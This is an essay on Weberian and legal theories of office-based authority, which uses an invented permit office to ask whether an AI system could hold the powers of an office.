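# Authority vested in offices rather than persons, and whether an AI system could hold it

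## What Weber meant by the authority of an office

Authority vested in an office belongs to a post and passes to whoever fills it. A judge can sentence defendants from the day she takes up her appointment, but she loses that power when she retires, although she knows as much law as before. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Office*, traces this arrangement from the magistrates of republican Rome to the American constitutions, and remarks that it puts power in common nouns instead of proper nouns. Laws empower "the Secretary" or "the governor", and a particular person is named only later, to fill the post.

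Most later writers on the subject start from Max Weber (1864–1920), a German scholar and one of the founders of sociology. Weber wanted to know why people obey commands, and he noticed that in modern states, armies, churches and companies they mostly obey rules and the offices those rules create, whoever holds them. If that is right, an AI system could perhaps take over the authority of an office. But offices may have no power of their own and only pass on the power of people, in which case the idea of an AI system holding one is much stranger.

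Weber left *Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (*Economy and Society*) unfinished, and his widow Marianne published it in 1921–22. Its English translators disagree about how to render the central word, *Herrschaft*. Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who edited the 1947 translation, conceded that it has no satisfactory English equivalent. He used "imperative control" for the general notion and "authority" where the people under command accept it as legitimate, which covers most of what Weber discusses. Others use "domination", "rule" or "rulership". In *Weberian Bureaucracy*, a survey of the concept and its reception, Sager and Rosser (2021) find the Parsons version inaccurate and prefer Keith Tribe's 2019 translation. The translations mostly agree on the points that matter for offices.

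### Power without authority, and the reverse

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (the English title of the work's first part), defined power, *Macht*, as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. Because this probability can rest on anything, including physical force, money, charm or blackmail, Weber thought the concept too shapeless to build a sociology on. He defined authority more narrowly, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content.

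Both definitions are about probabilities; Weber's word is *Chance*. In *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, the political theorist Andreas Anter infers from this that power comes in degrees, with no sharp line between having it and lacking it. The same is true of authority. If builders obey a stop-work order nine times in ten in one city and half the time in another, the order carries more authority in the first city, even if the two laws are identically worded.

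Weber's example of power without authority is a large bank with a monopoly position. It can dictate terms to its customers and force other banks into a cartel, but Weber denied that this alone gives it authority over them, because they accept the terms after weighing their alternatives. The big bank gains authority when its managers issue orders to the other banks, claim obedience whatever the orders contain, probably get it, and supervise how the orders are carried out. Weber admitted that the transitions are gradual. He also held that a worker who can get a court to enforce his wage claim has a right against his employer but no authority over him. By the same reasoning, an applicant who wins a permit in court has not acquired authority over the permit office.

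Authority without power is harder to show, but the definition of authority helps because it doesn't mention the commander's own will. Suppose a building inspector dislikes the local height limit and wants her neighbour to add a third storey. She orders him to stop at two, as the code requires, and he does. He has obeyed her command, but her will has not prevailed. Authority also doesn't require the means to overcome resistance. Weber noted that some administrative organs have no compulsory powers at all. Similarly, the arbiter of a chess club can disqualify a player, and the player will leave the table even though nobody in the room could have removed him by force.

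But in an earlier manuscript Weber called authority a "special case of power", and Anter accepts the formula, treating authority as power that has hardened into an institution. This is hard to square with Anter's own remark that authority, unlike power, has nothing to do with enforcing one's own will. Anter also reports that the early drafts used the two words loosely, so the later definitions, which allow one without the other, are probably the better guide. Still, a defender of the older formula could answer that the inspector's order carried out the will of the people who wrote the height limit, and that she only voiced it. The dispute over offices depends on whether that answer is right.

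### What people obey

Habit, affection and self-interest all lead people to follow commands, but Weber thought that even together they are too unreliable a basis for lasting authority. Rulers therefore also cultivate a belief that their commands are legitimate. Weber sorted authority by the kind of legitimacy that rulers claim, and his types are easiest to tell apart by asking what people think they are obeying.

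Under traditional authority, people obey the chief himself, out of personal loyalty. Custom determines who becomes chief and part of what he may command. Beyond that, he grants or withholds favours as he likes, and his staff are personal retainers.

Under charismatic authority, people obey an individual, such as a prophet, a war hero or a demagogue, because they believe in that person's extraordinary gifts. The leader calls disciples instead of appointing staff, and Weber found no careers, salaries, fixed rules or defined responsibilities among them. The authority lasts only as long as people believe in the leader's gifts. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after a defeat, a drought or a flood, and might have to abdicate, because people took such disasters as evidence that he lacked the quality that made him emperor.

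Weber's legal-rational type of authority is the one that uses offices. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* he describes its subjects as owing obedience to a "legally established impersonal order", meaning a body of enacted rules. They obey a person only because the rules put that person in the post, and only when the command is formally legal and within the scope of the post. The person giving the orders is bound by the same rules, and Weber applied this to the elected president of a state as well as to a clerk.

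The authority of an office extends only as far as the office does. A householder must follow a building inspector's valid orders about her staircase, but she owes him no obedience if he tells her to repaint her kitchen. Weber saw the same separation between office and person in the Catholic doctrine of papal infallibility, which covers what the pope declares *ex cathedra*, in the exercise of the office, but not his private affairs. By contrast, Weber says, the loyalty owed to a traditional chief is essentially unlimited within the area that custom leaves open. The permanence of a post does not by itself distinguish this type of authority, since kingship also continues after a king dies, and his son can inherit his subjects.

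Textbooks often put the point more strongly than Weber did. In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton wrote that authority "inheres in the office and not in the particular person" who performs the role. Weber claimed that people who obey an officeholder believe they owe their obedience to the rules, whereas Merton places authority in the office itself. Someone could accept Weber's claim and reject Merton's, arguing that people's beliefs about what they are obeying can be effective without the office containing any authority.

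### What separates an office from its holder

Weber listed the features of the bureaucratic office more than once, in different orders. The versions in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* and in the older, longer essay on bureaucracy, which English readers can find in Weber (1978), *Economy and Society*, overlap on the following:

- The work is continuous and follows general rules, which a newcomer can learn. Rulers of the ancient and medieval empires, by contrast, gave their most important business to table companions and court servants, on temporary and loosely drawn commissions.
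- Each office has a sphere of competence, the bounded set of matters on which it may act. This comprises a set of duties, the authority needed to perform them, and defined means of compulsion with conditions on their use.
- Offices form a hierarchy. Higher offices supervise lower ones and people can appeal from the lower to the higher, but a superior may not simply take over a subordinate's business.
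- Proposals, decisions and orders go into written files.
- Officeholders get their posts by appointment, on the strength of technical qualifications, which in the most rational case an examination or a diploma certifies.
- They receive a fixed salary in money, graded mainly by rank and usually with a pension.
- They own neither the post nor the money and equipment that go with it, and they must account for what they use.

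The ban on ownership probably does the most to separate the office from its holder. Weber observes that in the Middle Ages an office was normally a source of income, which its holder exploited for fees and rents. Army officers in some periods bought their commissions. When a holder can sell or lease his post, it is hard to distinguish the post from his property. A fixed salary also helps to separate them, because an official who lives on one has less reason to treat the post as property. Weber was careful to distinguish job security from ownership, which it can resemble. A judge whom the government cannot dismiss does not own her court, and is protected so that she can apply the law without fear of losing her post.

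Files and learnable rules also let a successor carry on. Much of what the last officeholder decided is on paper, and training can teach the successor how to decide the next case. Not everything long-serving staff know from experience fits on paper, though, and Weber thought this knowledge gave them a power of their own. Once an office exists, he wrote in the essay, a vacancy will always lead to a new appointment. The older translation that Hurst reprints in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* is more cautious, with the office only tending to continue under another holder.

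For Weber, a person who enters an office accepts a duty of faithfulness to its purpose, whereas a vassal or disciple was faithful to a lord or master. His best illustration is Bismarck, the German chancellor, who over many years in power removed every independent statesman and made his ministers completely dependent on him. When he resigned, he was surprised that they went on running their departments undismayed, as though he had been a replaceable part of the machine rather than the man who built it. The ministers may well have had excellent personal reasons to stay, which Weber would not have denied, but the case shows that their conduct in office did not depend on Bismarck's presence.

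This list of features is what Weber called an ideal type, a model that exaggerates certain aspects of reality and combines them into one consistent picture for comparison with real cases. "Ideal" here means pure, not good; he called the construct a utopia and wrote that nobody would find it anywhere in reality. Sager and Rosser complain that much of the later literature misread the model as a description of how bureaucracies work or as advice on how to build one. They also grant that the list is neither complete nor obviously coherent, and suggest reading it as a checklist.

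An elected sheriff and a parish clerk who keeps the records at home both depart identifiably from Weber's type, yet each holds an office. Weber himself made an exception for the head of the whole organization. So when asking who or what can fill an office, one can't argue that something is not an office simply because it lacks a feature on Weber's list. One would have to show what that feature contributes and that nothing else in the case contributes it.

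### Ana, Ben and the permit office

In an invented case, a city council passes an ordinance creating a building-permit office. The head of the office may grant or refuse permits for construction in the city, but must apply the building code and give reasons in writing. Ana, the first head, grants a permit for a garage and refuses one for a rooftop bar because its only staircase is too narrow. After nine years she retires, and the city appoints Ben, who has passed the same examination as Ana.

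The garage permit stays valid without Ben's signature. The bar owner's appeal against the refusal continues, and Ben now has to defend a decision he had no part in. Ana still knows the code better than he does, but her opinion of a staircase no longer binds anyone. Some years later Ben leaves as well, the council amends the ordinance, and an AI system takes over the post. The example only assumes these events for now, and it remains an open question whether a council could validly do this and whether the system would then hold the office in the same sense as Ana did.

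Real offices resemble this one but have more layers. Carpenter's example is the approval of new drugs in the United States. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, applications go to "the Secretary", who was at first the Secretary of Agriculture. The approval power later belonged to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the scholars Feinstein and Nou, whom Carpenter quotes, count 33 positions inside the Food and Drug Administration whose holders have since received it.

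In such a case, the question "who has the power?" combines three questions: what confers the power (its source), what has it (its bearer), and what uses it (its exerciser). For a charismatic leader, the last two hardly need distinguishing, since she both has the following and gives the orders. In the permit office, the bearer and the exerciser are different. The source is the ordinance or, traced further back, the council that passed it and the voters who elected the council. The exerciser is first Ana, then Ben, then the AI system. That leaves the question of what the bearer is.

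The office is the natural candidate for what holds the authority, since it is the only thing in the story that doesn't change. Donald Kurtz, who writes on succession to political office, describes offices as abstract positions vested with power and authority, which give the people who fill them access to other sources of power. On that description, the officeholder uses power that belongs to the office. Weber does not fit easily with this view. As Anter reads him, power cannot be possessed because it arises from action and remains tied to it, which fits Weber's general habit of explaining institutions by what individuals do. Lawyers, however, speak of legal powers, which are abilities that a rule confers to change other people's rights and duties, and which can exist unused. Ana could grant permits while she was asleep on a Sunday afternoon, in the sense that the power was hers to use on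 Monday.

During the weekend between Ana's last day and Ben's first, nobody can grant a permit, but the ordinance is still in force and the files are still in their cabinets. People who think the office itself holds the power will say it still exists that weekend, though nobody can exercise it. On the reductive account, statements about an office's power are only statements about the power of people. Its defenders will say that all that exists that weekend is a rule and the expectation that builders will treat as binding the signature of whoever arrives on Monday with a letter of appointment. Both sides predict the same events on Monday, so watching the permit office more closely will not settle their disagreement.

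The question, then, is whether the office itself has power or only channels power that people have. The channel view is easy to hold while Ana or Ben is at the desk, because one can credit the power to whoever is there. Once the AI system is at the desk, defenders of this view have to credit the power to people elsewhere, such as the council, the staff who enforce the refusals, the builders who comply, or perhaps the firm that supplied the system. Those who think the office itself has power avoid this problem, but they have difficulty with Weber's definition of power, which ties it to an actor's own will, because an office does not obviously have a will. His definition of authority requires only commands and a group that obeys them, though he assumed that a person would give the commands.

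## How rules attach powers to an office and pass them on

Ana could grant garage permits because a city council had passed an ordinance. The ordinance created a post, gave its holder certain powers, set out who may hold it, and specified which of the holder's acts count as acts of the office. Anyone contesting one of her permits can look for a fault at each of these points.

### What Ana changes by signing

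The usual analysis of legal powers comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). People's rights and duties can change through events that nobody controls, as when a child turns eighteen, or through deliberate acts, as when an owner signs over a car. When the change is deliberate, Hohfeld said, the person whose will controls it has a legal power, and the people whose rights or duties can change are under a liability (a word that implies no fault in his usage). Before Ana signs the garage permit, the owner has a duty not to build. Her decision alone ends that duty.

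Applicants have a legal power too, though a smaller one. Hohfeld pointed out that a traveller can put an innkeeper under a duty to take him in by asking for a room and offering to pay. Similarly, the bar owner who files a complete application puts the permit office under a duty to decide it.

Hohfeld also separated having a legal power from having permission to use it. A landowner who has promised one neighbour never to sell to another can still transfer the land to that second neighbour, though doing so breaks the promise. So if the city manager tells Ana to issue nothing in August and she issues a permit anyway, she has disobeyed her superior but the permit is probably still valid. But if she signs a paper raising the bar owner's property tax, the tax does not change, because taxes lie outside the office's sphere of competence. Hohfeld called this lack of power a disability, and it exists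 even if nobody forbids Ana to raise taxes or punishes her for trying.

This makes the ordinance unlike a law against theft. In "Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought it absurd to treat laws that confer legal powers as orders backed by threats. An officeholder who ignores the formalities for granting a permit usually fails to grant one, but does not break the law as a thief does.

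The formalities also determine which acts count as acts of the office. If Ana tells her brother over dinner that his conservatory looks fine, he still has no permit. Lawyers need a rule of attribution, which treats certain acts of certain individuals as acts of the office. Such a rule can also cover a clerk who stamps routine renewals, and some statutes attribute a computer's output to a minister. Similarly, in another chapter, *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart imagines a monarch who adopts a special style for legislating so that nobody mistakes his orders to his wife or mistress for law.

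Lastly, the ordinance identifies the head of the office by description, as whoever has passed the examination and holds the council's letter of appointment. Ben met that description on the Monday he started, although the council had never heard of him when it passed the ordinance.

### Rex and his son

Hart built his best-known argument about succession on that kind of description. He was arguing against a theory he associated above all with the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, which holds that law consists of the orders of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. Hart imagines a country where the theory seems to work. An absolute monarch, Rex, has ruled for many years by threats, and after some early trouble his subjects generally do as he orders. They don't need an opinion on whether he has a right to rule. Their habit of obedience is a relationship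 between each of them and Rex.

Then Rex dies, and his son, Rex II, issues an order. On Austin's theory it isn't yet law, because nobody has a habit of obeying the son. Until people have obeyed him for a while, the country has no lawmaker. Hart observes that this sometimes happens in troubled times, but in normal legal systems Rex II can legislate from the moment his father dies. Even if he died straight after his first order, before anyone could obey it, the order could still be law.

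To explain this, Hart relies on rules, which he distinguishes from habits. Most people in a town may go to the cinema on Saturday nights without anybody reproaching a neighbour who stays at home. If a group has a rule that men bare their heads in church, its members criticise a man who keeps his hat on, and they regard his lapse as a good reason for the criticism. At least some of them also see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. Hart called this the internal aspect of rules, and insisted that it is a critical attitude and not a feeling of compulsion. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way and also object when someone moves it differently.

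A rule can also cover people nobody has met yet. If Rex's subjects accept that they should obey the eldest living descendant of a certain ancestor, then Rex I was only the person who fitted that description at the time. His son fits it next, so the rule already gives him the right to legislate, whereas a habit of obeying Rex I applies only to Rex I.

Hart concludes that a habit of obeying the father does not make it likely that people will obey the son, and that a habit can't give anyone a right. The first conclusion is true of a country at its first succession, but people who have watched six eldest sons inherit the throne peacefully have fair grounds to expect a seventh to do so, whether or not they accept any rule. The second conclusion is stronger. Suppose a general seizes the palace on the night Rex dies and everybody obeys him out of fear. Some subjects will complain that the throne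 belonged to Rex II, and on the habit theory their complaint makes no sense.

A habit of obeying whoever is king depends on a rule of succession to settle who counts as king. A defender of Austin might appeal to such a habit because it would carry over unbroken from father to son, but Austin's theory was supposed to do without that rule.

The same rule also applies to the acts of past officeholders. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman of telling fortunes under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, although nobody then had a habit of obeying George II, who was king when it was passed. Hart's explanation is that courts apply a rule about what counts as law. They use it to distinguish a Victorian statute that Parliament never repealed from one that it repealed under Edward VII. They don't ask what the present sovereign tacitly wants, as they would if Thomas Hobbes were right that old laws stay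 in force because the present sovereign leaves them alone. Ana's garage permit survives her retirement for a similar reason. It was valid because the ordinance made the acts of the head of the office binding, and she was the head when she signed it, so it didn't need Ben's tacit renewal.

The rule still depends on people. Hart concedes that most citizens of a modern state know little about who is entitled to make their laws. They mostly acquiesce, while judges, legislators and other officeholders accept the rule. If those officeholders stopped accepting it, as in a revolution, Rex II would lose his right or never acquire it. A defender of the reductive account can therefore accept Hart's whole argument and add that the rule is itself something people do. An opponent can reply that these people are applying a standard to a post, and that one can't describe their practice by listing the kings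 they obeyed. Hart's argument refutes the idea that power passes from person to person by habit, but it doesn't show that the office itself holds the power between occupants.

### The king's second body

English lawyers faced the succession problem long before Hart, and some of them dealt with it by arguing that the king had two bodies. Kantorowicz's *The King's Two Bodies* (1957) traces the history of this idea, which allowed the monarchy to continue after each monarch's death. The book opens with a dispute of 1561 or 1562 over leases of land that Edward VI had made while he was a minor. The law normally protects minors from their own bargains. Lawyers for the crown argued that the king had a natural body, which could be a child's, and a body politic, which contained the royal office and could not be under age. Edmund Plowden, who published a report of the case in 1571, stated the resulting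 principle that nobody can undo what the king does as king on the grounds of his age.

As a ruling about an office, this is sensible. If Ben had passed his examination at seventeen and the council had appointed him, builders would not want their permits to depend on whether he was old enough to sign a lease. The talk of bodies seems to have come from the church. In *The Pope's Two Bodies*, Baldissone (2024) argues that churchmen described their officeholders as having two persons before lawyers described kings that way. He cites an anonymous Norman writer of about 1100 who described the pope as a man with many persons. Kantorowicz knew these texts, and he recognised a precedent for the king's two bodies in medieval ideas about the body of Christ, which could mean both an individual and the whole church. Baldissone objects to the order and emphasis of Kantorowicz's account.

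The English legal historian F. W. Maitland had read Plowden half a century before Kantorowicz and thought the argument nonsense. In his view, medieval lawyers had managed well enough with a king who was simply a man. Maitland (1901), in *The Crown as Corporation*, also asked whether the second body had ever had any practical effect. A great deal stopped when a king died, though nothing should have stopped if the king never dies. Judges and other officeholders lost their powers, because the king had delegated them and the delegation ended with his life. Lawsuits halted and had to begin again. Parliament removed these consequences one at a time by statute, and as late as the start of Queen Victoria's reign the army still had to renew all its officers' commissions under the new monarch's signature.

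The doctrine of the king's two bodies also did not separate the king's private land from the crown's. George III had to ask Parliament for permission to own land as a private person. Maitland gives the example of the tenants of Lord Derwentwater, a rebel whose estates passed to the king after the rising of 1715. The tenants had always paid a fee when their lord died. Because the king never died in law, they could hope never to pay again, and in 1738 Parliament had to pass a law requiring them to pay whenever a king died, as if he were a private person.

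Maitland wanted lawyers to drop the second body and recognise the state as an organised community with the king at its head. His evidence supports Hart's point. For centuries the king was immortal in English legal theory, but a king's death still interrupted government until Parliament made rules to prevent it.

### The parson's field

The corporation sole, a humbler relative of the two-bodies doctrine, is an office that the law treats as an artificial person with one human member at a time. A corporation aggregate, such as an ordinary company or a college, has many members. Maitland (1900), in *The Corporation Sole*, traced the idea to a problem about farmland. An English parish priest, or parson, had the use of land called the glebe, which passed to each of his successors. Between one parson's death and the next one's arrival, it was hard to say who owned it.

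Judges argued for generations about who owned a parson's church land. In a case of 1430, one judge held that the parson had only a life interest and that the rest belonged to the patron, the person entitled to nominate him. Another thought the parson must own the land outright, because he had never seen a life interest with nobody entitled to the land afterwards. The chief justice contrasted the parson with an abbot. When an abbot dies, he said, the land stays with the monastery because the monks are still there, but when a parson dies the church is empty. Later in the century Thomas Littleton, who wrote the standard treatise on English land law, concluded that between parsons the ownership existed only in the contemplation of the law or, as some people put it, in the clouds.

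In the sixteenth century lawyers began to call the parson a corporation, and around 1600 the judge Edward Coke turned this into a doctrine that artificial persons are either aggregate, like a college, or sole, like a parson or a king. Coke's corporation sole was still a mortal man who held land for himself and his successors, so when he died the ownership was suspended as before. Coke did not use the doctrine to make the office itself a person that could own the field between parsons.

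That was Maitland's main objection, and he called the result a "mere ghost of a fiction". Another concerned dealings between the member and the corporation. Eight men can sell their colliery to a company of which they are the only members, and an English court had treated such a sale as one by eight persons to a ninth. But a bishop could not grant himself a lease, because the lawyers saw only one person there. Maitland could find no case in which the man had sued the corporation sole or the corporation had sued the man. He added that executors and trustees also hold property for others, and nobody feels the need to invent an extra person for them.

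Maitland's objections apply to Coke's version of the idea and leave open whether an office could be a legal person under better rules. Parliament has since made some British ministers and commissioners corporations sole, by statutes that set out their capacity to own property and make contracts. A council could do the same for the permit office, which could then own its filing cabinets over the weekend. It still couldn't grant a permit, because someone has to decide the application, whereas owning property doesn't require anyone to act.

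### City, organ and officeholder

German public law separates an office from its holder without making each office a legal person. The legal person is the city or the state. It acts through organs, which are offices or boards with their own responsibilities, and individuals act for the organs. Such an individual, the officeholder, is called an *Organwalter*, roughly "steward of an organ." Ana's decision on the permit is therefore attributed to the permit office, which was responsible for making it, and through the office to the city, which must stand by the permit.

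Wallerath (2009), in *Verwaltungsstrukturen*, a chapter of an administrative law textbook, uses the names of ministries to illustrate the distinction between an authority and the person who heads it. Germans traditionally named an authority after the title of its head, such as "The Minister of the Interior". This became awkward once women held such posts and the name had to change with the officeholder. A name like "Ministry of the Interior" avoids the problem, but Wallerath remarks that the authority and its head must be kept apart in any case.

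Boards show the distinction more clearly than single-headed offices do. Some German authorities are headed by a group of equal members, such as the magistrates who govern certain cities, and the organ's will is whatever a majority resolves. If Ana voted to grant a permit on a five-member board and lost three to two, the board would have refused the permit even though she had not. A defender of the reductive account can still say that the refusal consists of five people's votes and a rule for counting them, but must include the rule, because the votes alone don't amount to a refusal.

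In the United States, federal courts make a similar distinction when somebody sues an officeholder. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kentucky v. Graham* (1985) arose from a police raid after the murder of a state trooper in 1979. Thirty to forty officers entered a suspect's father's house without a warrant and arrested everyone in it. The six occupants said the police had beaten and terrorised them. They sued, among others, the head of the state police, Kenneth Brandenburgh, both "individually and as Commissioner". The case settled for $60,000 on the second day of trial. The occupants then asked the state of Kentucky to pay their lawyers, and a trial judge awarded them $58,521 in fees.

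The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. It explained that plaintiffs who sue an officeholder personally seek damages from his own assets, and need to show only that he violated their federal rights while using state authority. He can claim immunities that protect individuals, such as having reasonably relied on existing law. Plaintiffs who sue him in his official capacity are in effect suing the government body he serves. They must show that its policy or custom played a part in the violation, and he cannot claim the personal immunities. Any damages come from public funds. Federal courts could not award damages against Kentucky without its consent or an act of Congress, so the occupants must have been suing Brandenburgh as an individual. Because they had won nothing from the state, they could not make it pay their legal fees.

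The two suits also proceed differently if the defendant dies. In a personal suit, the plaintiff has to continue against the officeholder's estate. In an official-capacity suit, the federal rules automatically substitute the successor. If a similar rule applied to the permit office and Ana died, the bar owner's suit against her as head of the office would become a suit against Ben without anyone refiling it, and her estate would not be involved.

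This is good evidence that lawyers can and must distinguish the office from the officeholder. It is weaker evidence that the office itself holds anything, because the Court looked past the commissionership to the state. The Court also makes an exception to its own formula. An official-capacity suit is normally a suit against the government, and a state is immune from suit in federal court. Yet plaintiffs may sue state officeholders in their official capacity for an order about future conduct, and the courts do not treat this as suing the state. Without this exception, federal courts could hardly stop a state policy that violates federal law. This suggests that judges decide whom an act belongs to partly by considering the consequences.

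A person can still be held liable for an act attributed to their office. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hafer v. Melo* (1991), a state officeholder argued that she could not be sued personally for official acts. The Court rejected this argument because it would have given state officeholders complete personal immunity for anything they did in office. The same dismissal or raid can therefore count as an act of the state for some purposes and as an act of the person who ordered it for others.

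### The empty post

Wallerath's textbook distinguishes *Errichtung*, the founding of an authority, from *Einrichtung*, which in the narrow sense means making it able to function. Founding an authority means deciding that there shall be one of a certain kind and fixing its responsibilities, seat and organs. Making it able to function requires staff and equipment. On the weekend between Ana's tenure and Ben's, the empty permit office has been founded but lacks part of what it needs to function.

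Vacancies can last for years. From January 2017 to March 2022, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees against dismissal and other penalties, had too few members to decide cases, and for the last three of those years it had none. Congress left the board's powers unchanged. The board's staff kept receiving appeals and preparing files, and more than 3,000 cases were waiting when new members arrived.

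Whether the board still had its power in those years depends on what having a power means. Hohfeld gives a legal power to the person whose will controls a change in somebody's rights. No such person existed, so on his definition there was only a rule under which somebody would have the power once appointed. People who think that the office holds the power will object that the new members can't have received something that had ceased to exist. The objection isn't decisive, because the rule could give each new member a new power on the same terms. Defenders of the office view can still reply that it is simpler to speak of one power that lasted throughout, as lawyers do. Littleton tried to say the same thing about land with his field in the clouds.

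Rules can preserve an office's responsibilities indefinitely without producing any decisions under them. Some permit laws seem to be an exception because they grant the applicant a permit if the authority misses its deadline. California's Permit Streamlining Act does this for many building projects, provided the public has had notice. Under such a law, a builder could obtain a permit even if the office were vacant. But the builder's rights would change because time had passed, under a rule the legislature had already made, and Hohfeld did not count that kind of change as anyone's exercise of a power.

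### Stand-ins and bad appointments

Governments usually prefer not to leave a post empty. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, when a post that requires the US Senate's approval falls vacant, the holder's first assistant normally takes over as acting officeholder, though the President may choose certain other people instead. An acting officeholder may generally serve for 210 days, or longer while a nomination is pending. If nobody may lawfully act after that, only the head of the agency can perform the duties that the law reserves to the post, and anyone else's attempt to perform them has no legal effect. An acting officeholder can thus use the powers of a post without going through the procedure for filling it, but the permission to do so still comes from a rule that describes who may step in.

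Decisions can stand even when the officeholder had no right to the post. Suppose the council appointed Ben at a meeting with too few members present, and nobody noticed for three years. Under the de facto officer doctrine in common-law countries, the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office properly generally remain valid for the public, even if a defect in the appointment later comes to light. German civil-service law has a similar rule for appointments that turn out to be void. These rules protect people such as a builder who applied at the right counter and got the right form, and who had no way of checking the council's attendance list. Ben gets less protection under the traditional American rule, since he can't claim the salary of a post to which he had no title.

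The doctrine has limits. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a member of the Coast Guard objected during his appeal that two of the judges hearing it had been appointed unconstitutionally. The Supreme Court set aside their decision and gave him a new hearing before a properly appointed panel, reasoning that people would have little incentive to raise such objections if they gained nothing by it. So a wrongly appointed judge's acts may not bind someone who objected in time, even though they can bind people who didn't object.

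The doctrine also requires that the office itself legally exist. The Tennessee legislature replaced the governing body of Shelby County with a new board of commissioners, which issued bonds to pay for railroad shares. The state's highest court then held that the legislature had had no authority to create the board. A bondholder argued that the commissioners had at least been de facto officers, but in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886) the US Supreme Court rejected the argument because there had never been an office for them to fill, which left the bonds worthless. By the same reasoning, a mistake in Ben's appointment would probably leave his permits valid, but if the council had no authority to set up the permit office, his permits and Ana's would all be invalid.

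## How obedience turns an office's formal powers into real power

Suppose the owner builds the rooftop bar despite Ana's valid refusal, the neighbours come to drink there, and nobody at city hall does anything. The refusal is still valid, but in Weber's terms the office has no authority over this owner, because authority is the probability that people will obey.

Weber treated legitimacy in the same way. A sociologist, he wrote, can regard it only as the probability that people will hold the relevant attitudes to a sufficient degree and act on them. Whether the council really has a right to regulate staircases is a separate question. Weber also recognized that some people feign loyalty out of self-interest, and others submit because they see no alternative. It is enough that most of the people whose cooperation the office needs, above all its own staff, treat the order as valid.

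### From a signature to an empty building site

Now suppose the permit office works. The owner starts building and a neighbour complains. A clerk looks up the address, finds Ana's refusal in the file, and sends an inspector, who posts a stop-work order. The contractor could lose his licence, so he sends his crew home. If he hadn't, the city's lawyer would have asked a judge for an injunction. Probably none of these people has an opinion about the staircase, and some have never heard of Ana.

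A file lets a clerk act on a decision she didn't witness. A budget pays for an inspector and his car, and his salary is the same whether or not a bar opens, so he doesn't depend on the bar's owner for his living. In a 1919 lecture on politics as a vocation, Weber said that lasting rule needs both a staff and the material means of administration, and that staff obey for pay and social honour as well as from belief. A contractor who doesn't believe in an ordinance will still obey it if he expects the licensing board and the judge to apply it.

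An order that depends on many people can easily fail to be carried out. If ten people must act on it in turn, each does his part 95 percent of the time, and their lapses are independent, the order is carried out only about 60 percent of the time. If supervisors catch and correct half the lapses, the figure rises to about 78 percent. Many tedious office routines, such as deadlines, copies and complaint forms, make it more likely that a signed order will be carried out.

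Weber thought a bureaucracy would work for almost anyone who got control of it. He wrote that even an invading enemy need only replace the people at the top. But in March 1920, a few months before Weber died, Wolfgang Kapp took over Berlin's government quarter with the help of a rebel brigade and declared himself chancellor. Many senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut the city down. He gave up after four days. The strike makes it hard to tell how much the civil servants' refusal achieved by itself, but having the desks, the files and some soldiers was clearly not enough. Weber's invader would also need staff who were willing to keep working.

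### Acceptance from below

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell telephone company for two decades, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that the person who receives an order decides whether it has authority. In his account, that person will accept the order only if he understands it, believes it is consistent with the organization's purpose, believes it is compatible with his personal interest as a whole, and is able to comply.

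An employee who checked every order against four conditions would have little time for other work. Barnard argued that each person has a "zone of indifference" within which he accepts orders without consciously questioning their authority. A soldier who has joined an army that moves its men around a region doesn't much mind which town he is sent to. The more the rewards of belonging exceed the burdens, the wider the zone is. Ana's clerk will stay late on a Thursday without question but would probably balk at backdating a letter, and if the city cut the clerk's pension, she might refuse to stay late too.

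Barnard added that colleagues who have a stake in the organization working put pressure on anyone who disputes ordinary orders. Together they maintain what he called the fiction that authority comes down from above. He thought this fiction useful because it lets people obey a superior without feeling personally servile.

Barnard distinguished authority of position from authority of leadership. Authority of position means that people give weight to orders from a superior position largely regardless of the ability of whoever fills it. Authority of leadership means that they follow someone for their ability, whatever their rank. Subordinates will accept orders far outside the zone of indifference from someone who has both. When Ben takes over the permit office from Ana, the clerk processes his routine instructions on the first morning. Ana could also have got the clerk to go out to a flooded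 building site on a Sunday, and Ben may need some years before he can.

A common complaint about Barnard's theory is that it leaves out coercion. Barnard can reply that a threat makes obeying in the subordinate's interest, which meets his third condition for accepting an order. But by that reasoning a man who hands his wallet to a robber has also accepted an order, and it becomes hard to imagine an order that people obey without accepting. The theory is more informative about the zone of indifference, the range of orders people follow without question, because it predicts that after a pay cut people will resist orders they followed the year before.

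The political scientist Herbert Simon built on Barnard in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and renamed the zone the "zone of acceptance". In his account, a subordinate accepts authority when he lets a superior's decision guide him without examining its merits. Persuasion differs from authority because it requires convincing the other person that the decision is right. Authority in Simon's sense can also run upwards. If Ana's clerk prepares renewals and she signs them without reading them, the clerk has authority over her, even though she is the clerk's superior.

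Simon also explained why anyone would agree to such a zone. In a 1951 paper he compared a sales contract, which fixes what the seller will deliver, with an employment contract, in which the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose later from a range of tasks. An employment contract makes sense when neither side yet knows which task will be the most useful and the worker doesn't much mind which one the employer chooses.

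The orders that staff will accept (the zone of acceptance) need not match the orders that the office may legally give (its sphere of competence). Staff may refuse a valid order, such as one to evict a family in winter, and the office then has a legal power without the authority to match. They may also collect a fee that the council never authorized, in which case the office has authority that it has no legal power to exercise.

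### Powers that last while people recognize them

Barnard and Simon explain why people go along with an order, but they say less about why the owner of the illegal bar is in the wrong even while he is getting away with it. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the American philosopher John Searle gives an account of such rights and duties in which they still depend on people. Unlike a knife, which cuts because of its shape, a twenty-euro note buys lunch only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle calls this kind of function a status function, and the rule behind it usually has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, Ana counts as head of the permit office in this city, and her signature on a certain form counts as a permit.

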